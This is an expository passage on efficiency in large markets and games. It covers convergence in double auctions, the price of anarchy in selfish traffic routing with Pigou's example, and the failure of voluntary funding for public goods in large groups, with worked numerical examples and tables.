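### Markets with many buyers and many sellers

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and the market sets a price at which reported demand equals reported supply. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) study a double auction with n buyers and n sellers. They prove that in any equilibrium traders misreport by an amount of order 1/n, and that the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/n².

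*The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) had earlier analysed a version that shows where these rates come from. Suppose n buyers each want one unit and n sellers each have one, with all values and costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The market sets the price at the (n + 1)th lowest of the 2n bids and asks. Buyers who bid at least this price trade with sellers who asked for less.

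A seller who trades never sets the price, so she gains nothing by asking for more or less than her true cost. A buyer's bid can set the price she pays, so she has a reason to bid below her value. Like a bidder for a second unit in the uniform-price auction, she weighs the chance that a higher bid will raise the price she pays against the chance that it will win her a trade.

Both effects require her to be close to the margin between trading and not trading. This is unlikely in a large market, but it is equally unlikely for both effects, so the small probability cancels. What matters instead is how far away the next bid or ask is. If it's very close, even a slight increase may win her a trade, so she shades very little. With n traders on each side, the typical distance is of order 1/n. In this example, the balance between the two effects gives a simple equilibrium in which every buyer bids

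n/(n + 1) × her value.

The lost welfare can be calculated from these bids:

| Buyers and sellers on each side | Buyers shade their bids by | Share of welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.0025% |

Shading by 1/n loses only about 1/n² of welfare, for the same reason as in Cournot's model. A trade fails only if the buyer's value is within about 1/n of the seller's cost. On average, there is at most about one such trade, and it is worth about 1/n, while all the trades together are worth about n/4.

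By comparison, the general bound on lost efficiency for separate auctions shrinks only like 1/√n. Feldman and colleagues allow any values and any bids, including those in the bullying auction, where every bid is either 101 or 0 and there is no nearby bid to overtake. They therefore have to rely on the small probability that a bidder is at the margin. In the double auction, values and costs are spread evenly over a range, so bids are close together and traders have a direct reason to be nearly honest.

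Fixing the price in advance would stop traders from gaining by misreporting, but the market would be much less efficient than a double auction because the price could not adjust to supply and demand. The numbers of willing buyers and sellers would rarely match. With 100 traders on each side and a price of 1/2, about 50 buyers and 50 sellers want to trade, but the two numbers typically differ by 5 or 6. If the market chooses at random who misses out, it loses about 5% of welfare, around 2,000 times as much as the double auction in the table. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives the general rates. Inefficiency is of order 1/√n with a fixed price and 1/n with a mechanism that uses two prices, compared with 1/n² for the double auction.

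A similarly fast rate holds when traders can trade more than one unit. In *Efficiency of large double auctions*, Cripps and Swinkels (2006) let traders own or want several units. Traders' values may come from different distributions and be related to each other, and the number of participants may be random. Instead of full independence, the theorem requires a mild condition called "a little independence". Inefficiency then disappears at a rate of 1/n^(2−α) for any α above zero. For α = 0.1, a market ten times larger has a loss about 80 times smaller, compared with 100 times smaller at the rate of 1/n².

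The theorem covers all equilibria except trivial ones, in which no trade occurs. It has to exclude these because a double auction of any size can have an equilibrium in which every buyer bids zero and every seller asks for more than anyone would pay. Trading posts can likewise stay closed in Postlewaite and Schmeidler's game.

In these models, each trader knows what the good is worth to her. Reny and Perry (2006) consider a harder case in which other people's information also affects its value, as with shares in a company. They prove that a large double auction usually has an almost efficient equilibrium if traders choose their bids from a fine enough grid of prices. Unlike the other results, theirs does not rule out bad equilibria.

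### Large markets that may stay inefficient

Small individual influence doesn't always bring the bound on the price of anarchy down to 1. For the greedy auctions described earlier, if no bundle contains more than d different items and the supply of each item is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues prove a bound that tends to d.

The remaining loss can come from the auctioneer's own procedure. Suppose there are 1,000 units each of two items. A thousand bidders want one of each and value the pair at 1.01. Another thousand want only the first item, and a thousand more want only the second. Each values that item at 1. If everybody bids honestly, the greedy auctioneer accepts all the bids of 1.01 first, which uses up every unit. Welfare is 1,010, while serving the other bidders would bring 2,000, about 1.98 times as much. Price-taking would not reduce this loss.

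A recent model has a limit of 2 for a different reason. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among people who contribute, for example, videos or music. Each person knows her own cost and decides whether to take part. The platform sees the contributions but not their costs. The price of anarchy here compares the value of the contributions with the best value the platform could get if it knew all the costs and only had to cover them from its budget.

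They analyse a rule that pays each participant in proportion to her marginal contribution, which is how much value the platform would lose if she left:

payment = budget × (her marginal contribution) ÷ (total value).

Let λ be the highest individual cost as a share of the budget. If contributions add less value when there are already many others, the price of anarchy is at most

(2 − λ)/(1 − λ).

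This is 3 when each person's cost is at most half the budget, 2.11 when it is at most a tenth, and 2.01 when it is at most a hundredth.

To see why, suppose someone whose cost is a share x of the budget stays out. If she joined, her payment would be at most her cost, so she would add at most x/(1 − x) times the current value. The costs of any group that the platform can afford add up to at most the budget, so the missing members of the best group would together add at most 1/(1 − λ) times the current value. Adding the current value itself gives the bound.

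An example with a budget of 100 reaches it. One contributor has no costs and adds a value of 90. Ten others each have a cost of 10 and would add a value of 10. If only the first takes part, she receives the whole budget. Anyone who joined her would contribute 10 of a total value of 100 and so receive a tenth of the budget, which only just covers the cost of 10. It is therefore an equilibrium for all ten to stay out. The platform then gets a value of 90 when it could have had 190, a ratio of 2.11.

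Smaller contributors reduce this ratio only slightly. If 1,000 people have costs of 0.1 each and would each add 1 to an existing value of 999, then by the same calculation none of them takes part, and the ratio is 1,999/999, or about 2.001. Each of them is negligible, but the platform still spends its whole budget on somebody who would have taken part without payment.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic payment rule that ignores costs and always has an equilibrium can guarantee a ratio below 2, even when λ is tiny. An example shows why for rules that treat equal contributors equally. Suppose 2,000 people each add a value of 1. Half have no costs, and the other half each have costs slightly above 1/1,001 of the budget. If the 1,000 people without costs take part and one more person joins, the rule must pay all 1,001 the same, so the newcomer gets at most 1/1,001 of the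 budget and loses money. The platform ends up with a value of 1,000, although its budget could cover everyone's costs and yield a value of 2,000.

The limit on individual costs matters a great deal in this model. Without it, the price of anarchy of any deterministic rule can be at least √(n − 1) with n people, even if people who are indifferent do what is best for the platform. Under the same assumption about ties, a rule that chooses at random between two payment schemes guarantees an average ratio of 3, however large individual costs are. When every individual's cost is small, the best known guarantee improves from 3 to 2, and deterministic rules cannot do better than 2 because the platform does not know people's costs.

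| Setting | Main conditions | Limit of the guarantee | How fast the remaining error shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, pay-as-bid or uniform price (Swinkels) | Every bidder small; uncertain demand or supply | 1 | Result about the limit |
| Several goods in separate uniform-price auctions (Feldman and colleagues) | Bidders randomly absent; bounded values and bids | 1 | 1/√n |
| One Walrasian mechanism for all goods (Cole and Tao) | Uncertain supply; gross substitutes | 1 | (log L)/L |
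| Fisher market with m goods (Cole and Tao) | Small budgets; gross substitutes | 1, compared with truthful reports | m/L |
| Double auction, one unit per trader (Rustichini and colleagues) | Independent private values | 1 | 1/n² |
| Double auction, several units per trader (Cripps and Swinkels) | "A little independence"; nontrivial equilibria | 1 | 1/n^(2−α), for any α > 0 |
| Greedy auction for bundles of up to d items (Feldman and colleagues) | Uncertain supply | d | Result about the limit |
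| Payments from a fixed budget (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Each cost at most a share λ of the budget | 2 | λ |

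## Does traffic become efficient when each driver is negligible?

Traffic becomes more efficient when each driver is negligible, but not fully efficient. If delays rise linearly with traffic, drivers who each choose their own quickest route can make total travel time up to 2.5 times as long as necessary. When every driver is a tiny part of the traffic, the worst case falls to 4/3 of the necessary time. Some inefficiency can remain because a driver who delays thousands of others by a fraction of a second each still adds a lot to their total travel time.

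### Four drivers and three towns

Suppose that each pair of three towns, U, V and W, is joined by two one-way roads, one in each direction. The two roads into U take no time. On each of the other four roads, the delay in minutes equals the number of cars. There are four drivers, one for each of these four roads, and each wants to get from the start of that road to its end.

If they all take the direct road, each journey takes 1 minute and the total is 4. But suppose that everybody goes through the third town instead:

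| Journey | Route | Minutes | Minutes if she switched to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | U–W–V | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| U to W | U–V–W | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| V to W | V–U–W | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| W to V | W–U–V | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The total is 10 minutes, and the price of anarchy is 10/4 = 5/2. No network with linear delays can have a higher price of anarchy, by the smoothness bound given earlier.

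Having more drivers doesn't by itself make traffic more efficient. With 25 separate copies of this network, there are 100 drivers and the ratio is still 5/2. But suppose each car is replaced by two half-size cars that each add half a minute to a road. The detour from U to V still takes 3 minutes, but the direct road would now take 2.5, so a driver would switch. The full-size car stayed on the detour only because it would have added a whole minute to the direct road.

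As the cars become smaller still, the efficiency loss in this network falls to zero. In a nonatomic traffic game, every route in use at equilibrium takes equally long, and no unused route is faster. Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that such an equilibrium minimises the sum, over all roads, of the area under the delay curve up to the current traffic. When a road's delay equals its traffic x, this area is x²/2. The total time drivers spend on the road is x², twice as much, so the equilibrium also minimises total travel time.

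### Pigou's two roads

Traffic can remain inefficient even when each driver is negligible, as an example from the economist Arthur Pigou (1920) shows. Suppose n drivers can choose between two roads. The first always takes 1 hour, and the second takes k/n hours if k drivers use it.

If a driver on the first road switched, her trip would take (k + 1)/n hours, which is at most 1. Switching saves her time unless all the others are already on the second road, in which case both roads take her an hour. So at every equilibrium in which nobody randomises, at least n − 1 drivers take the second road.

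If all n do, everybody needs an hour. It would be best to send half the drivers along each road. Half of them would then need 1 hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 for any even number of drivers. There is also a slightly better equilibrium, in which one driver stays on the first road, but its advantage disappears as n grows:

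| Drivers | Ratio at the worst equilibrium | Ratio at the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.333 | 1.213 |
| 100 | 1.333 | 1.320 |
| 1,000 | 1.333 | 1.332 |

Each driver in this game has negligible influence on any other driver. When everybody is on the second road, one car adds 1/n of an hour to each of the other n − 1 journeys, which is less than four seconds with a thousand drivers. But the delays from that one car add up to (n − 1)/n hours, or nearly an hour. A driver could spare the others this delay by switching to the first road, but she has no reason to, because her own journey would take an hour either way.

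The same cancellation happens on other roads. If the delay is c(x) when a fraction x of the n drivers use the road, one more car adds about c′(x)/n to each of xn journeys, so the total harm is about x·c′(x), whatever the number of drivers. Unlike a higher price, which benefits sellers, a longer delay benefits nobody.

A toll equal to the harm removes the loss. On the second road, c(x) = x, so the harm is also x. With a toll worth x hours, the road costs a driver 2x in total, so she prefers it to the first road only when fewer than half the drivers use it. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road, which is optimal. In general, the best traffic pattern is an equilibrium when each road costs c(x) + x·c′(x) instead of c(x) (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017, *When is selfish routing bad?*).

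The toll by itself doesn't make drivers better off, though. Those on the second road now drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the others still drive for an hour, so everyone bears a cost of 1, as before. The whole gain of 1/4 per driver is in the toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if they get some of it back.

### From 5/2 to 4/3

Pigou's example is the worst case for small drivers when each road's delay has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road. Feldman and colleagues prove this with the smoothness method. They take a fixed network and n drivers who each make up 1/n of the traffic, and approximate each driver's travel time by the time she would need if her own car took up no room.

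Suppose a road carries traffic y at equilibrium and should carry x. If the drivers who should be on it all faced the equilibrium delay, their total time would be x·c(y). The proof needs an inequality of the form

x·c(y) ≤ λ·x·c(x) + μ·y·c(y)

for every road. With c(x) = ax + b, it holds for λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, because xy ≤ x² + y²/4 (subtracting the left side from the right leaves the square of x − y/2). The limit of the price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ) = 4/3.

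With full-size cars, a driver who switches to a road finds y + 1 cars on it, including her own, so the proof has to bound x(y + 1) instead of xy. This extra car raises the bound to 5/2. When each car is 1/n of the traffic, the extra term shrinks from x to x/n.

This also shows how fast the bound improves. If the delay on a road never rises by more than L per unit of traffic (a Lipschitz condition), a driver who uses m roads misjudges her travel time by at most mL/n. As long as the average travel time doesn't shrink to zero, the price of anarchy exceeds the limit by at most an amount of order 1/n. (The paper's introduction states an even smaller error, but the proof gives order 1/n.)

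Making each driver negligible matters far more when delays rise steeply. Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which delay is a constant plus a multiple of the fourth power of traffic. The table compares the bounds for polynomial delays without negative terms. The atomic values are for cars of equal size and come from an exact formula that Aland and colleagues derived.

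| Highest power of traffic | Bound for full-size cars | Bound in the limit of tiny cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 268 | 2.15 |
| 8 | about 803,000 | 3.08 |

For powers up to d, the limit for tiny cars grows like d/log d, and the bound for full-size cars grows roughly like d/log d raised to the power d + 1. (Feldman and colleagues print the second exponent as d.)

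Pigou's example reaches every value in the last column if the delay on the second road is x to the power d. With d = 4 and everybody on that road, one more car adds about 4/n hours to each of n journeys, so each driver adds nearly four hours in total to the others' journeys while saving no time herself. Sending only 67% of drivers that way would minimize the average journey time, reducing it from 60 minutes to 28.

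Most networks do better than these bounds. Cominetti and colleagues prove that if the largest car's share of traffic tends to zero and the total traffic for each journey converges, the price of anarchy of any network converges to that of its nonatomic version. That limit may be 1, as it is for the three towns. The result holds even if cars differ in size and drivers randomise. All equilibria of the nonatomic version have the same total travel time, so the best and worst equilibria of the finite game must converge to the same ratio, as they do in Pigou's example.

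Their proof relies on random choices averaging out. If 10,000 drivers each toss a coin to choose one of two roads, the share on each road typically varies by only half a percentage point. The delay on each road is then almost predictable, and one car hardly changes it, so each driver chooses almost as she would in the nonatomic game. Cominetti and colleagues also bound how far the traffic on each road can be from its level in the nonatomic game. The bound is proportional to the square root of the largest car's share of traffic, but it becomes useless if the delay on some road hardly changes with traffic. Even large shifts in traffic then change travel times so little that one small car's effect can outweigh them.

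The mix of journeys can also be random. In *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, Lacker and Ramanan (2017) study a fixed network in which each driver's start and destination are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let R be the highest price of anarchy of the nonatomic game over all mixes of these journeys, which is at most 4/3 with linear delays. They prove that the probability that the price of anarchy exceeds R by any fixed amount falls faster than exponentially as the number of drivers grows.

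This is much stronger than what averaging alone would give. The probability of an unusual mix of journeys falls only exponentially, but even an unusual mix doesn't cause a high ratio, because the nonatomic bound holds for every mix. The 25 copies of the three-town network don't contradict the theorem, because they add roads along with drivers, so each road still has only a few cars.

### Small cars and rare cars

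Cominetti and colleagues also consider a case in which the number of drivers grows but each car keeps its full size. Each of n drivers turns up only with a small probability, such as 1/n, which puts one car on the road on average. This can describe a short period of time, in which any particular person is unlikely to be driving. As n grows, the number of cars on a road approaches a Poisson distribution rather than a constant. This distribution describes how many of a large number of independent, unlikely events occur.

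The two limits can have different prices of anarchy. Suppose two routes lead from start to finish. Each has one road whose delay equals its traffic and one road that always takes 1 hour, and the two routes have these roads in opposite orders. A link between the midpoints that takes no time lets drivers use both traffic-dependent roads and avoid both 1-hour roads.

With very many tiny cars and a total traffic of 1, everybody uses the link. Each congestible road then takes 1 hour, so the journey takes 2 hours. If the traffic were split equally between the two original routes, the journey would take 1.5 hours, so the ratio of the two journey times is 4/3.

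When cars are rare but full-size, a driver who turns up needs at least 1 hour on a congestible road, even if she is alone. Such a road is never faster than the one that always takes an hour, so the link doesn't help. At the worst equilibrium, each driver chooses between the two original routes with equal probability, and the ratio tends to 1.

The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose there are two roads. The first road's delay in hours equals its traffic, and the second always takes 2 hours. Tiny cars with a total traffic of 1 all take the first road and need 1 hour, which is optimal. Rare cars also all take the first road, but a driver there expects to meet about one other car besides her own, so she needs 2 hours on average. Assigning half the potential drivers to each road would reduce the average to 1.75 hours, so the ratio is 8/7.

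In this second limit, a driver's influence isn't negligible once she is on the road. She adds an hour to the journey of every other car on it, no matter how many other people could have driven.

Even so, uncertainty about who turns up lowers the worst-case inefficiency. In *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019) calculate the exact bound for linear delays when each driver turns up with probability at most p. This bound compares the equilibrium with the best routes a planner could assign before knowing who will turn up.

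| Highest probability of turning up | Bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 90% | 2.33 |
| 100% | 2.50 |

These bounds hold for any number of drivers. In the large uniform-price auctions described earlier, any fixed chance that bidders stay away brought the limit down to 1. In traffic, the bound stops falling at 4/3, because uncertainty doesn't make drivers take into account the delays they cause others.

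### More traffic instead of smaller drivers

The total amount of traffic can also grow. Each driver can then be negligible from the start, and we can ask how the loss depends on the volume of traffic. Suppose total traffic M uses Pigou's two roads, and the delay on the second road equals the traffic on it.

At equilibrium, everyone uses the second road until its traffic reaches 1, and any further traffic takes the first. A planner would stop adding traffic to the second road at 1/2.

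| Total traffic | Total travel time at equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.75 | 1.003 |

So the ratio is high only at intermediate volumes. But above a volume of 1, drivers waste a constant 0.25 in total, which is a small share of total travel time at high volumes only because that total is much larger.

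Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that, in every network with polynomial delays, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, if traffic for all journeys grows or shrinks in the same proportion. Road studies show a similar pattern in Boston, London and New York, according to *Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019).

The reason light traffic is efficient is often simple. If every journey has a single fastest route when the roads are empty, then in light enough traffic it is most efficient for all drivers to take the fastest route for their journey, and they do. The price of anarchy is then exactly 1.

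Efficiency in heavy traffic is more surprising, because drivers then delay each other the most. Suppose the delay c(x) on every road grows like the same power d of its traffic x. The total delay that one more car causes other drivers, x·c′(x), is then about d times the delay its own driver experiences. A toll equal to this added delay would multiply the cost of every route by about d + 1, so it wouldn't change which route is cheapest. Although drivers still ignore the delay they cause, each driver's quickest route is also the one where they delay others least.

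If the powers differ between roads, the ratio still tends to 1, but more slowly. With two roads whose delays are x and x², the loss as a share of the optimum is roughly 0.09/√M in heavy traffic, or a little under 1% when M is 100. But total travel time grows like M², so the total time wasted keeps growing.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2017) obtained a much faster rate for networks where the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic raised to the same power d. The excess over 1 is then at most of order 1/M^d, so with d = 4, doubling the traffic divides this bound by 16. But if some roads have a slightly higher power than others, the general bound may shrink only like 1/M^(1/(d+1)). With d = 4, doubling the traffic would then reduce it by only 13%.

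These results have exceptions. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct a network of three parallel roads where the price of anarchy exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount at every volume of traffic. One road's delay is x to the power d. The other two delays are the same power multiplied by a factor that keeps swinging between 1/2 and 3/2 as traffic grows. For d of at least 2, the delays always rise smoothly, but the ratios between them never settle. Real roads seem unlikely to behave this way.

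Uneven growth is a more realistic problem. Suppose Pigou's two roads carry one unit of traffic, and all additional traffic in the region uses a separate road that never gets congested and takes practically no time. Total traffic can then grow without limit while the price of anarchy stays at 4/3, because the roads where drivers delay each other get no busier.

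## When does negligible influence make outcomes worse?

Negligible influence can make outcomes worse when a group has to pay for something everybody will share, such as a flood barrier, and people can refuse to pay but can't be stopped from using it. The loss can then grow as each person's influence shrinks, until almost nothing gets built. In traffic, by contrast, drivers waste less time when each makes up a smaller share of the traffic, though some waste can remain.

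The main result comes from Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. A group faces a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to. Each person alone knows what a yes is worth to her, which may be negative, and the values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group says yes when yes is efficient tends to zero as the group grows. One of their examples shows that this can happen even when everybody knows from the start that yes is efficient.

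### Two people can fund what a hundred cannot

Suppose a project costs 1.5 per member of the group, and each member values it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average value is 2, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worth its cost.

Two people can manage this. The project costs them 3, so it is worthwhile unless both value it at 1. They could agree on the following rule:

- if both report 3, each pays 1.5;
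- if one reports 3 and the other reports 1, they pay 2 and 1;
- if both report 1, there is no project.

Someone with a value of 3 who tells the truth always gets the project and pays 1.75 on average, so she gains 1.25. If she reported 1, she would pay less, but her chance of getting the project would fall to one half and her gain would fall to 1, so she tells the truth.

In a large group, a false report of 1 would save her money at almost no risk to the project. No cleverer scheme avoids this. Whatever procedure a group uses, some scheme with truthful reports produces the same result, so it is enough to look at those. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the probabilities that the project goes ahead when a given person reports 1 or 3, and let T₁ and T₃ be her average payments. The scheme has to satisfy two constraints:

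- **Participation:** a person with a value of 1 must not lose by taking part, so Q₁ − T₁ ≥ 0.
- **Truth-telling:** a person with a value of 3 must not gain by reporting 1, so 3Q₃ − T₃ ≥ 3Q₁ − T₁.

The first constraint limits T₁ to Q₁. The second can be rearranged as

T₃ − T₁ ≤ 3(Q₃ − Q₁).

The difference Q₃ − Q₁ is the person's influence on the decision, which we can call D. So the scheme can charge high-value people more than low-value people only in proportion to their influence. If Q is the overall probability that the project goes ahead, the average payment per head is at most

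½Q₁ + ½(Q₁ + 3D) = Q + D.

The average cost per head is 1.5Q. Payments can cover this only if

Q ≤ 2D.

The probability Q that the project goes ahead is therefore at most twice the probability D that one person's report decides the matter. With 101 members, the earlier bound on influence implies that D is at most about 8%, so Q is at most about 16%. As D tends to zero, the group can collect at most 1 per head for a project that costs 1.5 per head.

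The exact limits are lower still. The best scheme goes ahead only when unusually many people report 3, and in those cases they must make up 62.5% of the group on average. The table shows what this allows, even if payments only have to cover costs on average:

| People | Probability that the project is worth its cost | Highest probability that it goes ahead | Best achievable welfare ÷ welfare under the best voluntary scheme |
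|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 71% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 49% | 1.38 |
| 20 | 99.4% | 31% | 2.14 |
| 50 | 99.98% | 9.7% | 6.9 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1.6% | 43 |

With 1,000 people, the project goes ahead less than once in a trillion times. The price of anarchy of any voluntary scheme is at least the ratio in the last column, so it grows without bound as more people join. But in the double auction described earlier, the loss tends to zero.

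Buyers in a market and people asked to pay for a flood barrier both have private information and little individual influence. A buyer who refuses to pay goes without the good, so having little influence only removes a reason to misreport what it is worth to her. But someone who refuses to pay for a flood barrier is still just as well protected, and having little influence removes her reason to pay.

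### The same problem in reverse

A similar difficulty arises when people must be compensated instead of charged. In *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, Rob (1989) studied a firm that needs every resident's consent to open a polluting plant.

Suppose the plant would earn 0.75 per resident, and pollution harms each resident by 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average harm is 0.5, so in a large town the plant is almost certainly worth opening. But a resident who suffers no harm can claim 1, and her claim will hardly affect whether the plant opens. To stop her from exaggerating, the firm must pay her nearly as much as it pays a resident who is harmed. Compensation then approaches 1 per resident, which the firm can't afford.

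A firm that sells a public good can try to restore people's influence by making it less certain that the good will be provided. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026), the firm maximises its profit in the worst case, then in the next worst case, and so on. A high-value customer has no reason to pay more than a low-value one if the good would be provided anyway, so the firm holds back provision even when many people want the good.

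For example, suppose 100 people each value the good at 0 or 1, and it costs 50. If 90 of them value it at 1, providing it would create a surplus of 40. By Kambhampati's bound, the probability that the firm provides it is at most about one in a thousand. The same cautious criterion selects efficient mechanisms when the firm sells a single item at auction.

### How the cost grows

These results assume the cost rises in proportion to the number of people. This assumption fits a sewage system better than a radio broadcast, which costs the same however many people listen.

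*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) finds where the boundary lies when the lowest possible value is zero. The most that a voluntary scheme can collect from n people then grows only like √n. Suppose 10,000 people each value a project at 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that together they value it at about 10,000. Let D be the increase in the project's chance of going ahead when one person claims a value of 2 instead of 0. Anyone can claim 0 and pay nothing, so a person with a value of 2 will pay at most 2D, and the average payment is at most D. Since D is at most about 0.8%, the group can collect at most about 80 in total.

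If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability that the good is provided tends to zero. If it grows more slowly, Xi and Xie construct a scheme that is nearly efficient and covers its costs in large groups. The scheme provides the good when total reported value exceeds a threshold set slightly below the total the designer expects. Total reported value then almost always exceeds the threshold, but each report still has just enough influence to make people pay their small shares. The designer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

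So large groups can fund cheap public goods voluntarily. The impossibility concerns goods that require a substantial payment from each person.

### Making everybody pay

Governments usually finance expensive public goods through taxes. If everyone in the first example has to pay 1.5 whenever the project goes ahead, whatever they reported, a false report saves them nothing.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, point out that negligible influence helps in this case, as it does in competitive markets. A person's report doesn't affect her payment or noticeably affect the decision, so she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth and has no reason to lie. The authorities can go ahead with the project when the average reported value exceeds the cost per head.

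With finitely many people, a report can still occasionally decide the outcome. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, considers a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in which people pay equal shares of the cost, and anybody whose report changes the decision pays extra. The extra payments create a budget surplus, which tends to zero in probability as the group grows. In the first example, a person's report can change the decision only if the group's total value is within 1.5 of the total cost. With 100 people, the expected gap between the two is 50.

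Hellwig also allows for a common shock that shifts many people's values together, which makes the reports more useful. When values are independent, a planner who knows their distribution can predict the right decision for a large group without asking anyone. After a common shock she needs people's reports, and compulsory equal shares still let her collect that information.

Some people lose under this solution. In the first example, everybody with a value of 1 pays 1.5. They might have agreed to the rule before they knew their own values, since the expected gain was 0.5 per person, but they would refuse once they knew.

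Bierbrauer and Hellwig see a further problem, because people who expect to lose may act together. In their example, a public good costs 4 per head, and each person values it at 0, 3 or 10. Suppose half the population values it at 3, 30% at 10 and the rest at 0. The average value is 4.5, so the authorities should provide the good. But each person who values it at 3 then loses 1. If these people all report 0, the average reported value falls to 3 and the project stops.

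Members of this group can change the outcome together, though none can do so alone. Bierbrauer and Hellwig consider rules for a single indivisible project under which higher values never make provision less likely. They show that such a rule can resist these coalitions only if it depends on how many people are for or against the project, and not on how strongly they feel. In the example, 30% of people favour paying 4 for the good whether the middle group makes up half the population or a tenth of it, so a vote gives the same result in both cases, even though the project is worthwhile only in the first. Compulsory payment therefore removes the individual incentive to lie, but it may still not lead to the efficient decision when groups can organise.

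### Keeping out those who don't pay

Providers can exclude people from some shared goods, such as cable television or a gated park. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) shows that this changes the result for large groups. A fee makes each person's use of the good depend on her own payment, even though her payment has no noticeable effect on whether the good exists.

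A fixed fee raises revenue per person equal to the fee times the share of people who would pay it. As the group grows, the probability of provision under the best scheme tends to 1 if the highest revenue per person that any fixed fee can raise exceeds the cost per head, and to zero if it falls short. In a large group, a fixed fee does nearly as well as any more complicated scheme.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 4, and the good costs 0.75 per head. Without exclusion, a large group can't fund it voluntarily, because anyone can claim to value it at 0. If non-payers can be excluded, a fee of 1 leads three quarters of the people to pay, which exactly covers the cost. Welfare is then 1.125 per head, compared with 1.25 if everybody could use the good, a ratio of 1.11. The difference comes from excluding the quarter who value the good at less than 1, who would have benefited from it and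 could have been let in at no cost.

A profit-maximising firm would charge 2. Half the people would pay, and welfare would be only 0.75 per head, a ratio of 1.67. In Norman's model of a project with a fixed size, such a firm decides whether to provide the good nearly as a benevolent planner would, but charges too much for it.

Excluding people who don't pay helps little in the first example. Half the people would pay a fee of 3, which would raise an average of 1.5 per person across the whole population. That would just cover the project's cost, but the project's value to those admitted would be no higher than that cost.

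### Changing what people can refuse

A person's bargaining position depends on what happens if she refuses a deal. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) applies this to a polluting firm. If the firm has the right to pollute, residents must pay it to stop, so they understate the harm. If each resident has the right to clean air, the firm must compensate them, so they exaggerate the harm.

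Neeman considers rights between these extremes. The firm may produce up to some level without permission but needs everyone's consent to exceed it. A resident might then either pay for less pollution or be paid to accept more, so she has reasons both to understate and to exaggerate the harm it does her. If the level is suitably chosen, these incentives can balance well enough for voluntary bargaining to be efficient.

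This works only if, at some level of rights, the firm and every resident would accept the efficient agreement rather than keep their rights. Neeman gives a formula for the range of suitable levels, but the range can be empty, in which case an arbitrator would have to impose the outcome. The range depends on people's preferences and beliefs, so lawmakers need some idea of them when they set the rights. Small errors do not matter if the range is wide.

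If lawmakers already know roughly how much production is best, they can set the legal right near that level, and people will need little bargaining. The solution therefore seems most useful where the efficient outcome is fairly predictable and the difficulty is getting people to pay for it.

### Using what people know about each other

The impossibility also depends on values being independent. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, lets a common factor, such as new scientific evidence, affect how much pollution bothers everyone. People who suffer harm then think it more likely that others do too than people who don't. A mediator can use this difference in beliefs to make false claims unattractive.

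Suppose 100 residents each suffer a harm of 0 or 1. They all have the same chance of suffering harm, and that chance is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The mediator pays people who report harm only if all 100 report it. A resident who suffers harm thinks there is a 2% chance that the other 99 do as well, while a resident who does not suffer harm thinks the chance is 0.02%. The promised payment is therefore worth 100 times as much to a resident who suffers harm.

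As the town grows, the cost of discouraging false claims disappears. Pesendorfer proves that in large enough towns the plant can open exactly when it should, nobody loses on average by taking part, and no resident ever has to pay. The proof assumes that every situation in which all residents suffer the same harm is possible, and that revenue has to cover compensation only on average.

The payments are peculiar, though. If the plant earns 0.5 per resident, it should open when at most 50 of the 100 suffer harm. To compensate residents for the risk of harm, the scheme would pay each of them 12.75 when all 100 report harm, or 1,275 altogether. But in that case the plant doesn't open, so there is no pollution to compensate for and no revenue to fund the payments. Residents who suffer harm when the plant does open receive nothing. Residents are willing to take part only if they care solely about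 average payoffs and trust the mediator's probabilities.

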